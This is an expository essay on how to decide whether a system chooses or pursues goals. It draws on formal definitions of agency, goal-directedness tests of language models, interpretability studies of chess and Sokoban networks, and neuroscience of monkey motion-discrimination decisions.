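One test compared two explanations, device and agent, for the movements of a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to the square in front of it and its own last move, which allows about 280 trillion different tables of responses. An agent aimed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all. Neither explanation fitted 100 random moves well, and the probability of an agent was 8%.

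This method penalises a utility function built to fit the recorded behaviour by giving less starting weight to goals with longer descriptions. In the general version of the theory, a goal whose description takes ℓ bits gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ. A goal that has to list everything the system did is about as long as the record itself, so it starts with a tiny weight and has no advantage over the plain record.

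The answer depends on which explanations the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents had to keep a single goal, the device explanation fitted better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent explanation fitted much better. They accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

A verdict of "agent" also doesn't mean that the system compares options. They give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go. Without search, the network only reacts to the position, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights, so they think there is a strong case for describing the network as an agent. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room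 near this temperature" are about equally simple.

### Would it act differently if its actions did?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects. The paper uses the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe to show what is wrong with looking only at what a system does. The rock is very good at stopping water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

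In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and by going left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Going left is now the better way to end up on the right, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. It will also change direction if someone moves the cheese to the other side.

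Further interventions show that the mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues built an algorithm that uses such experiments to label some variables as decisions and others as the goals they serve. They proved that it labels them correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. When a person and a robot assistant share a goal, which breaks one of the assumptions, the algorithm counts them as one agent.

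The made-to-measure utility function doesn't help a system pass this test, because it doesn't specify what the system would do if its actions had other effects. Surprisingly, a thermostat is not an agent by this definition. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour during training and the behaviour is then fixed.

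The three-move program seems to belong with the thermostat. Suppose an engineer crosses two wires, so that the message "A" makes move B on the board and "B" makes move A. The program still sends "B", and White loses a rook. If the engineer also corrects the routine that works out what each message does, the program will send "A", with no change to its scores or how it compares them. One could call this correction informing the program or redesigning it, and the result of applying the definition depends on which description is used. Either way, the program needs a much smaller correction than a thermostat, which has no routine for working out what its signals do.

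### How much does the goal help to predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, raised another objection to the adaptation test. The test requires someone to label certain variables, such as the rule for how the mouse slips, as "mechanisms", and its result can change if the same situation is drawn without those labels. They preferred a graded measure, closer to Dennett's approach, of how much assuming a goal improves predictions of behaviour.

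Take a single decision with n possible actions. For a given utility function U, their model of a goal-seeker picks action d in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of d in s). When β is 0 the model picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The goal-directedness of the actual behaviour π is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of the average, under π, of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

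This is the improvement over random guessing when β has its best value. (MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.)

Suppose a mouse goes towards its cheese 80% of the time, and that getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The best model also predicts 80%, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements are just as predictable from the cheese's location.

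Success is also weaker evidence that a system was aiming for a goal when many policies would achieve it. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the best policy scored 37.8 for goal-directedness when the goal region was one square long and 18.9 when it was four squares long.

We can also use the measure to search for the utility function that predicts best, but this again allows a function made to fit the behaviour. If the utility may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score. For the three-move program that is log 3, or about 1.10, whether we say it compares worst cases or just likes B. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the utility depend only on other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. That leaves only three goals to consider: wanting the cheese, wanting to miss it, and not caring.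 For a chess program, the result of the game would be a sensible variable, but the position after the move would be a poor one because it usually shows which move the program played.

A low score may therefore mean only that the observer picked the wrong variable. The score also depends on the situations in which the observer measured it. As MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment. Similarly, the opponent with a thousand games and no three-move traps could find that "it plays to win" scores high on those games and still not know how the program will handle the trap. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from ones that only happened to fit.

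### Does it depend on the frame?

All of these tests require someone to decide something first, such as which goals to consider or which variables to measure. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. On the definition they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these depends on a frame of reference:

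- One can draw the boundary around the thermostat alone or include the heater.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables one uses to describe it.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and only some further principle rules this out.
- A fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule does.

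The chess program can look both adaptive and rigid because it plays move A instead of move B when a pawn guards the rook, but never changes how it gets from a position to a move.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but a passenger who wants to know when the train will arrive has good reason to measure its speed relative to the station. Someone repairing a thermostat has similar reasons for drawing the boundary in one place rather than another. Two observers who agree on a frame can also still be wrong about what the system will do.

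Some engineers simply choose a frame and work within it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for example, defines agency by the adaptation test and calls this a functional notion, not one about experience. Taylor would probably have said that this definition leaves out desire.

### Goals in language models

With a language model, a researcher can set the goal in the instructions and ask how hard the model works towards it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with tasks about stacking blocks. Poor results alone wouldn't show a lack of effort, since the model might not be capable of better. They therefore measured each model's abilities on smaller tasks, estimated how well it would do if it used them fully, and calculated

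GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 19 cm, and the model builds one of 18 cm. Its score is 3/4. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

In one task, the models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were off by about 10%. They could measure each block as often as they liked and average the results. Many of them took too few measurements, although they could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task. Most of the models, tested in March and April 2025, fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts that encouraged the models helped only a little.

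These scores separate not trying from not being able, which a record of successes and failures doesn't do. This works only if an ability shown in a small task is still available in a larger one. A person who can add up a bill at home may get it wrong in a noisy restaurant, and it would be unfair to blame a lack of motivation. The scores also can't reveal a goal that nobody gave the model, since the researchers decide in advance which results count as good.

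Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for signs that a model has a goal over and above its record of behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through grids towards a goal square. Its moves were less often optimal when the grid was larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

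Then they added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

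"It wants to reach the goal square" predicts most of these moves but not the detours. One could add a second goal, such as collecting keys, or say that the model has a single goal and that keys distract it. Both descriptions fit the 17%, but they would predict different results if the researchers moved the key further and further from the route. A system that values keys should give up the detour at a fairly steady distance, while a distraction might depend more on where the key appears in the text. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't settle how a model represents and pursues its goals, and they also examined the network's internal activity for a map of the grid and a plan of the next moves.

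## The same moves from tables, search programs and neural networks

Two machines can play the same move in every position and still arrive at it in different ways. Suppose someone ran the three-move program on every possible chess position, wrote down each move, and built a second machine that looks up the position in this list and plays the move beside it. Nobody could do this in practice. Shannon estimated in his 1950 paper that a dictionary of positions would need about 10^43 entries. But if the second machine existed, nobody could tell the two apart by their moves, even though "It compared its moves and B came out best" would be true only of the first.

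### Block's machine

The American philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

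Block imagined an enormous but finite list of all the conversations that people could type in an hour. Programmers keep only the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and store them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. Each time the judge replies, the machine searches again for conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine could talk sensibly for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

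One objection is that any machine's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block replied that if people gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own. But if Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers must have thought of that pun and put it in. By this standard, Shannon's program has at least a little intelligence of its own, because it can find good moves in positions that Shannon never considered.

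In a chess example that Block also gave, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, one as Black and the other as White, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. Anyone who saw only his moves would think he was a genius. If someone compared alternatives before Jones moved his bishop, it was the grandmaster at the other board.

Block didn't say what kind of process intelligence requires, and he accepted that Martians who process information very differently from people could be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to his argument, says the problem is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processes. Whoever is right about intelligence, Block's argument is easier to make about choice. Choice in the working sense is a process by definition, so a machine that only looks up its moves doesn't choose them, however well it plays.

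### Real tables

Chess programmers have built endgame tablebases, which give the result with best play of every position with only a few pieces left, and often the number of moves it takes to win. To build one, a computer starts from all the checkmates and works backwards. It marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. When it can mark no more positions, the rest are draws. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings, and some of the wins in them take more than 500 moves.

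These tables usually store results, not moves. Suppose White has a king and queen against a lone king. One queen move leads to a position marked as a win in four moves, another to a win in seven, and a third to a draw by stalemate. A program that uses the table has to list these moves, look up the result of each and take the quickest win. It chooses in the working sense, though it looks only one move ahead and relies on the table for its scores. If the table stored the best move beside each position, the program could play the same game by printing that move, without comparing anything.

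### Changing a score instead of the board

An engineer could tell the three-move program from its table by changing a score while the program runs. If the engineer overwrites the −5 under A with +2, the program plays A instead of B. The table has no such score to overwrite, so it still gives B.

The engineer has to change the score, not the board. If the engineer added a White pawn that guards the rook, both machines would play A, because the table has a separate entry for the new position, copied from what the program would play there.

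The −5 did affect the table, since B is listed only because of a search that used that score. "It plays B because A could lose a rook" is therefore true of both machines in a way, but it describes what happened just before the move in the program and what happened when someone filled in the table. "It compared A with B just now" is a stronger claim, and an engineer who opened the machine and found only a list would know that it was false.

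### The edge of the search

Besides falling into traps, a program that searches only a few moves ahead makes stranger blunders, which we couldn't predict from "it chose the best move". *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) named one cause the horizon effect, in which anything that would happen after the search stops doesn't affect the program's scores. Programs of the time played out any captures before counting the pieces, to avoid stopping halfway through an exchange, but they could still miss threats that weren't captures.

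In one of Berliner's positions, White's program searches three half-moves (a half-move is a move by one side) and then plays out the captures. A Black pawn is attacking White's bishop. The bishop can retreat to b3, but another Black pawn will then advance to c4 and trap it. The program reasons roughly as follows:

1. It tries the retreat. Black advances the pawn to c4, White makes any move, and the search ends. The captures show that White loses the bishop, which costs 3 points by Shannon's weights.
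2. It tries pushing a pawn to e5 first, where it attacks a Black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black's better reply is to take the pawn.
3. White now retreats the bishop to b3, which uses up the third half-move. No capture wins the bishop at this point, so the program finds that White has lost only a pawn, which costs 1 point.
4. It therefore pushes the pawn.

The pawn push has only delayed the advance to c4. On the program's next turn, the bishop is in trouble again. According to Berliner, the program would probably give up a rook for a Black bishop, losing 2 points, because that again leaves just enough time to retreat its own bishop before the search ends. It still loses the bishop later, so White loses 6 points in all by Shannon's weights, when an immediate retreat would have lost only 3. Berliner had seen programs delay a loss like this for five or six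 moves in a row.

The same limit can make a program count a gain that won't last. In another of his examples, a knight on e5 would be well placed for White, but Black can drive it away at once. A program that searches five half-moves ahead exchanges pawns and then rooks first, so that the knight reaches e5 on the last half-move of the search. The program gives White credit for the knight because the search stops before Black's reply.

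A commentator who saw the pawn push might say that the program sacrificed a pawn to save its bishop. That describes what its search found, but the commentator would be surprised when the bishop fell anyway. A programmer who knew the search depth could predict both the push and the loss of the bishop, and could add that searching two half-moves further along this line would show that the push was a mistake. Some programs did extend their most promising line in this way, but Berliner pointed out that they could still miss a threat that needed two moves.

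However, a blunder like this doesn't prove that a machine is searching. A machine that looked up its moves in a table copied from this program would make the same pawn push without doing any search. This makes it hard to tell whether neural networks trained on the results of search are searching themselves.

### Chess without a programmed search

Such networks can play very well. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained several to imitate Stockfish 16, a very strong chess program that searches. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, with a twentieth of a second for each move. Making the resulting 15.3 billion estimates one at a time would have taken about 24 years.

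The largest network had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes a position and a move and estimates the chance of winning. Ordinary code runs it on every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without trying out replies. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, but its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggested several reasons, including that the two groups of players may not be comparable and that its occasional tactical mistakes may hurt it more against programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish under the time limit used in training.

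Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every position with a forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network's scores didn't distinguish quick wins from slow ones. In one game, a smaller version had a checkmate in three moves but started one that took five. Since it stored no plan between moves, it might have started a different checkmate on the next move, and it sometimes drew games it had been winning. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that hands such positions to Stockfish, so a search program did occasionally help.

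They also trained networks to predict Stockfish's best move directly, without scoring each move. Small networks trained this way solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for small networks that scored moves. Much of the difference seems to come from the amount of training data, since each position provides only one best move but many scored moves.

The version that scores each move compares moves, because its last step is to find the highest score. But we can't infer from its playing strength how the network computes each score.

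### Looking for future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside a network of this general kind. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search, but the researchers switched off the search and used only the policy network, which goes directly from a position to a probability for each move. The network has 15 layers, and each layer updates a set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

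They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a weaker network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve those. They also discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black can only reply by taking it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the rook only reaches that square later. They tested this in three ways.

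**Replacing activations.** For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed a great deal but the weaker network's hardly did. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. In the middle layers, this had an unusually large effect when the square was the destination of White's second move, such as h4. The average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

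Parts of the network called attention heads carry information from one square to another. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the square of White's next move back to the square of the first move, such as from h4 to g6. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect at least as large as lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%.

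A probe, a small separate model trained on Leela's activations, predicted White's next move correctly 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time when trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

Together these results are good evidence that Leela represents a later move and uses it to determine the present one. They don't show that it compares lines of play, because Jenner and colleagues examined only one line in each puzzle. They also selected puzzles that seemed to require look-ahead and that Leela had solved. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, Black's reply landed on the same square as White's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles.

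### Several lines, and a forgotten solution

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) searched Leela's activations for moves further ahead and for signs of more than one line of play. The activations contained some information about moves as far as the seventh half-move, though little at that distance. The results depended heavily on the kind of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when Black captured the piece that had just moved. It also mattered more when checkmate was coming. When all three half-moves went to different squares, no single head mattered much.

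Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Replacing the activations for a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if it compares the two. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one of the two leading moves will tend to help the other. But it does suggest that later moves in both lines affect the result. Cruz acknowledged that the experiments couldn't settle whether Leela was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

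A more serious qualification is that Leela can find a winning line and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted a method for reading off the move Leela would play if its network stopped after any given layer. In many puzzles, which they called forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end. Using selection rules similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

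Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found similar but somewhat weaker signs of look-ahead. The forgotten puzzles required a different kind of move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead of the correct one. They found that the last layers increasingly favoured moves that keep the king safe and reduce the opponent's threats. When they adjusted the activations so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same adjustment, Leela solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

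To test whether training had taught Leela to play the quiet move in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces its training data. On average, 93.1% of that search went to the correct move, so Leela would have learned to prefer that move if these positions had come up in training. The preference for safety probably works well in ordinary games and fails in these unusual positions. The researchers didn't find out exactly how the network implements this preference, and they tested for causes in only one version of Leela.

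This complicates any explanation that relies on the look-ahead alone, because someone who had found the checkmate in Leela's activations would have predicted the wrong move. The case resembles the program that computed a reason to play B but printed its move because of a fault in the output routine, except that here the computed line often had some influence on the result, but too little to decide it.

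### Two routes in Sokoban

A network that plays Sokoban offers a clearer comparison. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes across a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards, and nobody programmed a search into it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a plan in the network's activations that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes moved in circles, which gave it more time to compute.

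A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how it builds the plan. The network has several grids of activations that match the squares of the puzzle, and most of the important ones stand for a direction. A high value on a square of the "down" grid means that a box on that square will go down. From these values the network builds a route:

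1. Short pieces of route appear next to the boxes and the targets.
2. The pieces grow step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They mostly continue straight and turn when they have to.
3. If a piece runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger one is left.

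To test the last step, Taufeeque and colleagues made a level with two equally good routes for a box, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but one soon became slightly stronger and suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" grids, the network could no longer compare the routes, and both stayed active.

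They also cleared the stored values of the 59 grids that hold the plan, which reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they cleared the other 37 grids. The same kinds of structure appeared in four other networks they had trained separately.

The network doesn't seem to represent the lengths of routes. It generally takes the shorter of two because the pieces of a shorter route usually join up sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take a longer route instead. Saying that the network prefers short routes is therefore like saying that the chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The description predicts the network's behavior well, but the preference is a side effect of how the network builds routes.

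### What counts as comparing?

Anyone can print the list of moves and their scores from Shannon's program. A neural network contains no such list, so researchers have to decide what would count as one.

The last step of the calculation is too weak a basis for saying that a policy network chooses its move. The network produces a number for every move, and the program usually plays the move with the highest. But a machine could do the same with a table that stores three numbers for the three-move example, say 10 for A, 70 for B and 20 for C. This machine compares the numbers, so it just about meets the working definition, but they don't depend on anything it represents about where the moves lead.

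A better test is to change how the network represents the result of one move and see whether its preferences change accordingly. Suppose a network plays B in the three-move example. We would look for the activations that represent Black's good reply to A and replace them with activations from a similar position in which that reply fails. If the network then played A, it would have been using the reply much as the search program uses the −5. If it still played B, we would need another explanation, such as a habit of playing safe moves.

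The Sokoban network does well on this kind of test because researchers can see both routes and remove the competition between them. The evidence for Leela is more mixed. In some positions, changing its representation of a later move changes its preference between two first moves, but in others a preference for safe play overrides what the look-ahead found. Jenner and colleagues thought the network that imitated Stockfish might also have learned to look ahead, because it is similar to Leela in design and strength, but they didn't examine it.

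### Choosing or recalling?

Leela's network also learned from a search, which had explored the moves in each training position. Training pushed the network's probability for each move towards the share of the search that the move had received. One could therefore say that both networks only reproduce comparisons that another program made, as the table does.

The networks can't often be recalling whole positions, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions that Ruoss and colleagues used had appeared in the training data. Their largest network was also too small to hold a plain copy of that data. Each of the 15.3 billion estimates fell into one of 128 bands, so storing them all separately would take about 13 gigabytes, even without the positions. The network's 270 million parameters would take about one gigabyte at 32 bits each. To do well, it had to learn regularities that also hold in new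 positions. Unlike Block's machine, which repeats a programmer's pun, the network has no Stockfish move to repeat in most of the positions it meets.

But a network that doesn't recall a move doesn't necessarily choose it. McCarthy thought that practice often turns comparison into reaction, and training on search results may do something similar. An experienced player who recaptures a queen without thinking isn't remembering that exact position, but she may not be comparing moves either. A network could likewise react to learned patterns in quiet positions and look ahead in sharp ones. Whether Leela chose a particular move may therefore depend on the position.

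The question is easier to answer when Leela plays with its search on, as people normally use it. Sandmann and colleagues found that, with enough search, the full program recovers the forgotten solutions. It needs more search than it would with the preferences from the second-to-last layer, because the last layer directs it away from the winning move. The search counts how often it explores each move and plays the one with the highest count, so anyone can see what it compared by printing the counts.

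## What choice explains in animal brains

Nobody can print out the contents of a brain the way they can print the counts that Leela's search keeps. Saying that a monkey's brain decided to look left explains no more than the spectator's remark that the program chose B. A better explanation has to describe how the monkey gets from what it sees to what it does. Researchers have made much progress on this with a task that has only two possible answers.

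### The moving-dots task

A monkey watches a patch of dots on a screen. Some dots move together, either left or right, and the rest move at random. The monkey reports the common direction by moving its eyes to a target on that side, and it gets a reward if it is correct. Experimenters make the task harder by reducing the share of dots that move together.

*Dynamic Excitatory and Inhibitory Gain Modulation* describes two versions of a task in which a monkey judges motion. In one, the monkey watches for a second and then waits for a cue before answering. In the other, it answers whenever it is ready, so experimenters can measure both its accuracy and its response time. Monkeys answer faster and more accurately when the motion is stronger. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* gives a similar example from outside the laboratory, in which a driver in fog may need longer than usual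 to tell whether a traffic light is red or green, and may still get it wrong.

### Adding up noisy evidence

The drift-diffusion model accounts for both measurements with a single process:

1. A running total starts at zero.
2. In each short interval Δt, the total changes by vΔt, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of s√Δt. The drift v is the average strength of the evidence for the correct answer, and s is the amount of noise.
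3. If the total reaches an upper bound, +a, the animal gives the correct answer. If it reaches −a first, the animal gives the wrong one.

It follows that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as va/s² grows. The decision time leaves out the time it takes for signals to travel from the eyes and for the eyes to move, so researchers add a constant for that.

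If the noise is 1 and we measure time in seconds, three settings give these results:

| Drift v | Bound a | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 s |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |

Raising the bound from 1 to 2 makes the animal more accurate, because a brief run of misleading noise is less likely to carry the total to the wrong bound. It also makes decisions take more than three times as long. Doubling the drift improves accuracy by the same amount but makes the animal faster. An observer would therefore need to measure decision times as well as accuracy to tell whether a monkey had become more careful or had been watching clearer motion.

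If the experimenters used only one strength of motion, a good fit would prove very little, because they could match almost any accuracy and mean time by adjusting two numbers, v and a, much as someone can always write a utility function that fits the behaviour. The model becomes testable when the strength varies unpredictably from trial to trial. The monkey then can't know in advance how strong the motion will be, so its bound should start at the same level on every trial.

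Suppose the monkey is right 73% of the time at one motion strength and takes 0.92 seconds on average. The experimenters infer that the drift v is 0.5 and a is 1. If drift is proportional to motion strength, then doubling the strength should give 88% and 0.76 seconds, without adjusting either value. With no common motion, the monkey should be right half the time and take a²/s², or one second, on average. If it took only half a second, the model would be wrong somewhere. Saying that the monkey decided doesn't imply any of these figures.

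### Why a good fit isn't enough

The simplest version of the model implies that wrong answers take as long on average as right ones, but in difficult tasks people and monkeys are often slower when they are wrong. Researchers can account for this by letting the drift vary between trials, or by moving the bounds closer together as time passes. These changes may well be correct, but each adds an adjustable parameter, which makes a good fit easier to achieve.

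Quite different processes can also produce the same general pattern. For example, a machine could trade speed for accuracy without keeping a total of the evidence. It would take one noisy sample of the motion at a time, discard any that weren't extreme enough, and answer on the first that was. If the samples average 0.5 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and the machine waits for one beyond 1 in either direction, it is right about 82% of the time and needs about three samples. If it waits for a sample beyond 2, it is right about 92% of the time but needs about 14.

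Only one of the two processes compares anything. A running total weighs all the evidence for one answer against all the evidence for the other, while the other process reacts to the first strong sample. An animal that keeps a running total therefore chooses in the working sense, provided that it also represents the two eye movements. It compares evidence about the dots, whereas the chess program compares the outcomes of its moves. Researchers have to look inside an animal to find out which process it uses.

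### Neurons that seem to keep the total

Many of them have looked in the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, a region towards the back of the brain. Each of its neurons responds to a particular part of the visual field and is active before the monkey moves its eyes there. In *Response of Neurons in the Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman and Shadlen (2002) recorded these neurons during the moving-dots task, with one of the two targets placed where the neuron responds. When the monkey went on to pick that target, the neuron's firing rate climbed gradually while the monkey watched the dots. It climbed faster when the motion was stronger, as a running total would.

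Churchland, Kiani and Shadlen (2008) compared choices between two directions with choices between four. Firing began at a lower rate with four directions but reached the same level by the end of the decision. This suggests that firing must rise to a fixed bound, and that it has further to rise when there are more alternatives to rule out. The researchers also found that part of the rise depended only on elapsed time, which may make the monkey answer eventually even if the evidence is poor.

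Recordings can also correct an interpretation that fits the behaviour. *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* reports on 70 neurons from two monkeys, half of them recorded when the monkeys were working for speed and half when they were working for accuracy. The firing started higher when the monkeys were hurrying, but it ended at about the same level in both cases. A monkey that hurries makes more mistakes, and the natural interpretation is that it has lowered its bound. But if the brain keeps a separate total for each direction, raising both starting points has the same effect on behaviour as lowering both bounds, so nobody could have told from the monkeys' answers which had happened.

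Researchers usually average a neuron's activity over many trials, which can mislead them. If a neuron jumps from a low rate to a high one at a different moment on each trial, the average rises smoothly even though the neuron's own rate never does. Their interpretations may also be circular. *The Role of the Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Huk, Katz and Yates, 2017) describes how recordings from LIP shaped theories of decision-making, while those theories shaped how people interpreted the recordings. A researcher who already believes in a running total may see one in any rising firing rate.

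### Switching the neurons off

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, asked whether LIP activity might track decisions without affecting them, as a scoreboard tracks a football match. They compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to motion.

They first measured how closely each neuron's activity was related to the monkey's choice across trials with the same dots. Suppose an observer sees a neuron's activity on two such trials, one ending in a left choice and one in a right choice, and guesses which was which. If the neuron's activity were unrelated to the choice, the observer would be right half the time. The average was 54% for MT neurons and 70% for LIP neurons. By this measure, LIP seemed the more likely place for the decision.

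Katz and colleagues then injected a drug that temporarily silences neurons. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5%. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, it fell by 3.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Electrodes beside the needle confirmed that the LIP neurons had stopped firing. Silencing LIP also affected another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. They picked the target on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often.

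There was a great deal of evidence that LIP decides which way the dots are moving, but anyone who claims this now has to explain how the monkeys decided almost equally well without it. LIP may receive a copy of a decision made elsewhere, or other areas may take over when it fails. Similarly, if a chess program ran on two processors and the second took over whenever the first stopped, disconnecting the first wouldn't change the move, even though the first had been computing it.

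There is evidence that LIP has some influence on decisions. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) applied a small current to groups of LIP neurons, and the monkeys more often chose the target those neurons respond to. Katz and colleagues objected that the current can also activate connected areas. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports that silencing LIP on one side did bias the decisions of four monkeys at first. The bias faded within each session and across sessions, while the neurons were still silent. Katz and colleagues had looked for this kind of recovery in their own data and hadn't found it, so takeover by other areas is a plausible but unproven explanation of their result.

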